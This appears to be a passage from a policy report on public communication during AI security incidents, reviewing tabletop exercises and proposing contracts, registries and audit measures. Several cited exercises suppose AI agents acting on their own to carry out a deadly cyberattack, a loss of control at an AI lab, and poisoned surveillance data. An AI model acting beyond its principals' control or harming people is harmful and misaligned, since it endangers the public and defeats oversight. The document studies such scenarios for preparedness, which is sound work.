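In June 2024 CISA held the US government's first exercise with companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia, working through a simulated attack. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that CISA and the companies learned whom to contact on the other side. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise, which tested a draft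 playbook with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The four objectives listed for the series concern sharing information and responding to the attack, and none mentions the public.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, ran a larger exercise on 11 February 2025, during the AI summit in Paris. Participants discussed a data leak through an AI office assistant, then an attack in which a foreign state poisoned an airport's video surveillance data. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) recommends prompt, transparent crisis communication, with technical experts on hand and press officers who have learned about AI beforehand. It reports 200 professionals, while ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices* gives 250 participants. The difference, presumably the 50 facilitators and observers, is the kind of discrepancy a fact sheet catches.

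The ANSSI participants wanted customers to hear how an attack affected them, what to do immediately, and when to expect repairs. They also wanted public messages to be "factual and reassuring" and to limit harm to the organisation's reputation. Those aims conflict when the facts aren't reassuring. An exercise where everyone plays the victim won't reveal that conflict, because nobody has to announce that their own system carried out the attack.

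Two American simulations in 2025 came closer to that situation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes one from April, about a possible loss of control at an AI lab. Afterwards one participant said there was "no plan, no manual" for such an event, and doubted that anyone could write a comprehensive one. A protocol for public statements is easier to write because it doesn't have to foresee what the AI will do.

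In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the other scenario four times at RAND, an American research organisation. Current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's security advisers after a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They learned only in the second half that AI agents had acted on their own. They saw the attack as an act of war if China was responsible, but wanted China's help at once if a rogue AI was. An official who named the wrong culprit in the first hours could make the right response much harder, which supports keeping guesses out of first statements. Players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, and advice to the public can meet the same test. They chose to discuss how the public would react in only two of the four runs.

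The most relevant findings come from *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which reports on sessions with 15 to 20 senior officials each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had publicly backed and funded. Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent their time debating whether they faced a crisis, and they depended on what the developer chose to tell them. They judged specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. That supports warning the heating company before the public, but it is an opinion officials formed during a game and is weak evidence of how real people would respond.

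AI companies also rehearse, but apparently for a different purpose. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been planning for the political aftermath of a catastrophe, and that the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises, and Anthropic declined to comment. The story appeared on the morning of 9 October, hours before Anthropic and the Super Intelligence Force issued their conflicting accounts.

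None of these accounts describes a developer and an overseer writing public statements against a deadline. ANSSI's free English-language kit would be a good base for such an exercise because its scenario already unfolds in stages. The organisers would add a four-hour deadline and a surprise call from a reporter. Afterwards, 20 people who had not taken part would read the statements and say who was harmed, what those people should do and whether the developer and overseer disagreed. If half of the readers got the last answer wrong, the dissent notes would need rewriting. At least one exercise a year should start on a Sunday evening.

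### Where the agreement lives and what enforces it

| Home | Whom it binds | What enforces it | How a latecomer joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing contract | One developer and one institute | Either side can end the testing | It signs its own contract |
| Code of practice | The developers that sign | The regulator's supervision | It signs the code |
| Statute | Every developer above a threshold, and government agencies | Fines and courts | The law covers it automatically |
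| Industry body | Member companies | Expulsion and embarrassment | The members admit it |

The quickest way to adopt the protocol is to put it in a testing contract, because developers and institutes already have them. But a government can rewrite these contracts, as the United States had done with CAISSI's agreements by May 2026. The EU's code of practice covers only notification, but it already requires much of what a fact sheet needs. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a report must cover the timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the model's part in the chain of events and the root cause, and the company must keep its records for at least five years. This would be very useful to an outside reviewer.

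The Frontier Model Forum has legal and technical arrangements that let its six members exchange warnings without breaking competition law. Overseers aren't members, but the Forum wants to explore sharing with governments and to admit other developers. Its agreement limits how members may use the information they receive. The permitted uses include responding to incidents but not informing the public, so a member couldn't include another's warning in a public statement unless the members changed the agreement.

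Only a statute could give an overseer a legal right to publish, but it would also be the slowest option to pass and to correct. Until one exists, the practical course is to attach the same ten clauses to every testing contract and offer them to the AI Office as an annex to the code.

Few of these homes have penalties that would worry a large developer. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies file dated plans stating what they would do in a given scenario. Good plans could help a company qualify for government contracts or public computing resources. A company could also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. Shamir and colleagues likewise suggest using public funding and procurement to get more information out of developers.

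A company should forfeit its bond for publishing late, not for being wrong, since a company that loses money over every correction will stop making them. A bond also can't discipline an overseer. If the AI Office is seven hours late, the most anyone can do is publish that fact and let members of the European Parliament ask about it. Mengesha thinks transparency, even without legal commitment, may be enough to improve coordination substantially, but this is untested because nobody has built the registry.

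The protocol needs a rule for late joiners, or each new signature will reopen the negotiation. A developer that joins in 2028 would accept the core text as it stands, fill in its own annexes and pass an unannounced phone test before its signature took effect. It could propose changes at the next annual review. An affected company joins mid-incident without signing anything, so the developer should be able to send that company a one-page summary of its rights, in its own language, during the first hour.

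Some developers will never sign. An overseer can still send them technical traces and ask whether the agent is theirs, though they needn't answer. Open-weight models are harder to deal with, because their developers can't switch off the downloaded copies. In the European exercises, the officials lost their leverage when an open-weight rival to FlowGPT appeared in the second half. In such a case the heating company and the BSI could still issue their warnings, but nobody could give the developer's part of the statement.

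### Measures for an audit

| Measure | How to count it | Leipzig incident | Hugging Face break-in, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to first statement | From when the developer links its system to the incident | 8 | About 24 |
| Updates on time | Scheduled updates and overseers' forms that met their deadlines | 6 of 7 | None to count, as OpenAI promised its report without a date |
| Errors that outsiders found first | Corrections that began with somebody other than a signatory, an affected party or an evaluator | 1 of 3 | Not clear from the public record |
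| Contradictions left standing | Conflicting statements on one point after 15 days, with no dissent note | 1 | At least 1, as OpenAI wrote both "could have" and "should have" about its missed signals |

The contradiction in Leipzig is over the date. The developer added a time zone to its page at hour 24, but the heating company never changed its notice, which still gives 6 May with no explanation.

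Companies can improve each of these numbers without improving their conduct. The first measure starts at discovery, so the audit should also report how long discovery took, which was about four days in Leipzig. A developer could miss fewer updates by promising fewer, unless the protocol fixes the schedule. A count of zero errors found by outsiders means little if the developer has released no logs or technical details for them to check. Contradictions disappear if the overseers copy the developer, so the audit should report the number of dissent notes beside the number of contradictions.

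An auditor should publish counts, not percentages, because a single late form in a year with two incidents would make compliance seem to have collapsed. The auditor should also be independent of all the parties. Mengesha suggests a technical panel with rotating members for the registry, and the same panel could do the counting. It would need the fact sheet's edit history and the phone records, since the public pages wouldn't show that nobody at the AI Office answered the phone on Sunday evening.
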